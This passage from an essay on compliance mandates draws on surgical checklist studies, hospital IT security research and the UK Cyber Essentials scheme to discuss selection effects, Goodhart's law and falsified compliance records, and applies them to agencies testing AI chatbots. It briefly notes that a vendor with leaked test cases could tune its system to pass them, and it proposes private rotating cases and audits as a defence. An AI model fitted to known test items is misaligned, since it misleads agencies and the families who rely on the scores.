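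Hospitals that can finish a twelve-step program may also be better at other things. In a 2019 debate, *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?*, David Urbach and Justin Dimick pointed out that deaths in South Carolina as a whole had not fallen significantly. The statewide rate went from about 3.45% to 3.36%, and the 14 hospitals did nearly 40% of the state's inpatient surgery. Alex Haynes and Gawande, on the other side, agreed that capable teams are the most likely to use a checklist well, but said such teams still need good tools. Both men worked on the Scottish study, and Haynes led the one in South Carolina, so much of the favorable evidence comes from the checklist's designers.

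Results from a Dutch hospital show how strong selection effects can be. Compared with before the hospital introduced the checklist, the odds of death were more than three-quarters lower among patients whose teams completed all of it, and 57% higher among patients whose teams skipped it. The checklist can hardly have caused that increase, since it wasn't used on those patients. Staff probably skipped it in emergencies, when patients were already in more danger.

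A randomized trial avoids this problem, but by 2019 researchers had published only one, in two hospitals. It found fewer complications but no statistically significant fall in deaths. The evidence for a large effect is weaker than the checklist's popularity suggests. But the evidence doesn't show that mandates fail either, since Scotland's program was also mandatory. Scotland gave hospitals more help, and Ramsay and colleagues followed them for longer. Either difference could explain the better result there.

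### Early and late adopters

The timing of adoption may matter as well as support. In *Customization or Conformity?* (1997), James Westphal, Ranjay Gulati and Stephen Shortell studied how total quality management, a method for continually improving an organization's work, spread through more than 2,700 US hospitals. Early adopters tailored it to their own needs and became more efficient. Later adopters tended to copy what had become the standard version, and they gained legitimacy instead.

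An agency that adopts an AI test for legitimacy may likewise do well in an audit without chatbots getting any better. However, the hospitals chose when to adopt, so the early ones may simply have been better managed. There is a partial check from Ontario, where Urbach and colleagues compared hospitals that started before, around and after April 2010 and found that the early ones did not benefit more. But all of them started within little more than two years of each other, which may be too short for a difference to appear.

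*When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Corey Angst and colleagues, 2017) used data on more than 5,000 US hospitals and 938 data breaches between 2005 and 2013. Some hospitals were substantive adopters, which make security part of daily work, and others were symbolic adopters, which have the technology but change little else. Symbolic adoption is an example of the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described. Buying more security technology did not by itself reduce breaches. It worked better for substantive adopters, and the benefits took time to appear.

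Angst and colleagues used a statistical model to infer which hospitals were symbolic adopters, without observing anyone at work. These hospitals tended to be smaller, older and for-profit. A small hospital may have more breaches because its only technician is overworked, even if its managers are sincere. If so, a stricter rule without more staff would not help much.

### A short list for small organizations

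A small organization may cope better with a few basic requirements. The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme, which began in 2014, has five: firewalls, secure settings, prompt updates, limits on access, and protection against malware. The government requires certification for some of its contracts, and other organizations can get it voluntarily. An assessor reviews the organization's answers to a questionnaire and, for the more demanding version, Cyber Essentials Plus, also tests the organization's computers.

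The UK government says that organizations with these controls make 92% fewer insurance claims. The controls probably help somewhat, because many attackers rely on known flaws that an update would have fixed. The State Department also found this when it invited people to break into its network.

But the organizations that get certified may already be more careful than the rest. Suppose 1,000 careful firms each have a 1% chance of making a claim in a given year, and 1,000 careless firms each have a 5% chance. If only the careful firms get certified, and all of them do, they will make about 10 claims and the careless firms about 50. That is 80% fewer claims, even if the certificate changes nothing. For the difference to reach 92% without any effect from the certificate, the careless firms would need to be more than twelve times as likely to make a claim. That seems like a lot, so the controls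 probably help, but we can't tell from this figure how much.

A mandate could make the effect easier to measure. Researchers could compare the claims of firms that got the certificate only because a contract required it with those of similar firms whose contracts did not require it. Both groups would then include careless firms.

### When the measure becomes the target

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it to control people. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. For example, when nobody cares about a hospital's checklist records, a full record is decent evidence that the team did the checks. Once the hospital's reputation depends on the records, staff have a reason to fill them in even if they skipped the checks, because ticking the boxes is quicker than doing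 the work.

Facey, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical safety checklist compliance process as a moral hazard*, watched 51 operations at a large Canadian teaching hospital. Nurses often ticked every box before the operation began. Teams rarely held the final debriefing, but the record nearly always showed that they had. The hospital had to report its compliance rate, which was linked to government funding, and nobody audited the figures.

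The nurses had reasons for this. An empty box could come back as an error weeks later, when no one remembered the operation, sometimes to a nurse who had not been there. Many did not consider "no" a real option on the form. The surgeons usually led the checklist, but the hospital made the nurses vouch for it, although they had the least power over the procedure and some were reluctant to challenge a surgeon.

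*Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared the records of 45 operations at a Copenhagen hospital with video. The records showed 89% of the checklist items as done, and the video showed 47%. The researchers counted an item only if somebody said it aloud, so they may have missed some silent checks. Habit may also explain part of such gaps. *Mining the Gap* (Turley and Brindle, 2026) discusses a Belgian team that also reported more than observers saw, possibly because the checklist had become routine.

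The same thing can happen to an AI test without anyone lying. As with leaked DualChem questions, a vendor that gets hold of the food agency's 300 cases could correct its system's answers to those cases without helping most families.

Outside checks limit this, and they don't have to cover everything. The 45 videos were enough to estimate the Copenhagen figure to within about 4 points. An agency could have an outsider rerun a random sample of its tests, or pay for an inspection like the one in Cyber Essentials Plus.

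Changing the test also helps. If the food agency writes 50 new cases each year and keeps them private, the vendor gains little by memorizing the old ones. The agency should keep some private cases the same so it can tell whether a worse score means a worse chatbot or harder questions. Renewing a procedure can help too. Staff at two academic hospitals completed more of the surgical safety checklist after it was redesigned and reintroduced, according to *Transforming team performance through reimplementation of the surgical safety checklist*.

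Deaths are much harder to fake than ticked boxes, but tying consequences to outcomes can punish small organizations for bad luck. The median Ontario hospital did 654 operations in three months. At the provincial death rate, it would average between four and five deaths over that period, but about one time in ten it would have eight or more by chance. A hospital that loses money for each death may also turn away the sickest patients. Similarly, an agency judged by how many of its decisions are overturned on appeal could improve its record by making it harder to appeal.

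### Applying the findings to AI

Practical help is the condition with the strongest evidence, and it may matter even more for AI. A surgical team can use the checklist several times a day, while a small agency may test one chatbot a year and forget much of what it learned between tests. A team of testers that moved between agencies would get more practice.

Local adaptation would probably work for AI evaluation too, within limits. Scottish hospitals could adjust the checklist, but they still had to stop and go through it. The AI equivalent would let the housing agency rewrite the food agency's test cases but require it to set a maximum error rate and name an official who can stop the launch. No study has tested exactly this combination, and the Scottish program changed too many things at once to show which mattered.

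Checking whether the work was done may be easier for AI testing than for surgery. An operation happens only once, but software can save every test question and answer, and an auditor can rerun the test if the vendor keeps the version that was tested. These methods don't work for human review, because someone would have to watch recruiters or examine what they opened to find out whether they read the applications that an AI tool scored poorly.

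The short baseline is harder to transfer to AI. Giving antibiotics shortly before an operation will probably still be good advice next year. Cyber Essentials can require organizations to install important security updates within 14 days because those updates usually make a computer safer. But an update to an AI model may not be an improvement, as with the truck-spotting software. A baseline for AI would therefore have to consist of continuing duties, such as rerunning a private set of cases after every update and stopping if the error rate passes a limit set in advance.

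These duties could take two caseworkers nearly a quarter of the year if the vendor updates the model every month and they need a week to mark the answers each time. The agency could have software mark most of the answers and the caseworkers check a sample, or negotiate a contract that lets it put off updates until it has tested them.

Constant changes to models also make it harder to find out whether a testing rule works. If chatbot errors fell from 6% to 3% in the year after a new rule, the rule might have caused the drop, or vendors might have released better models. Researchers could not tell which from a before-and-after study like those in Ontario and the eight hospitals. OMB could introduce the rule in different agencies at different times, in random order, so that researchers could compare agencies with and without the rule that were using the same models in the same month.

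Hospitals routinely record deaths, but there may be no record when a chatbot wrongly tells a family not to apply for food assistance. Before such a trial could start, the agencies would need a way to find those families, perhaps by calling a random sample of the chatbot's users.
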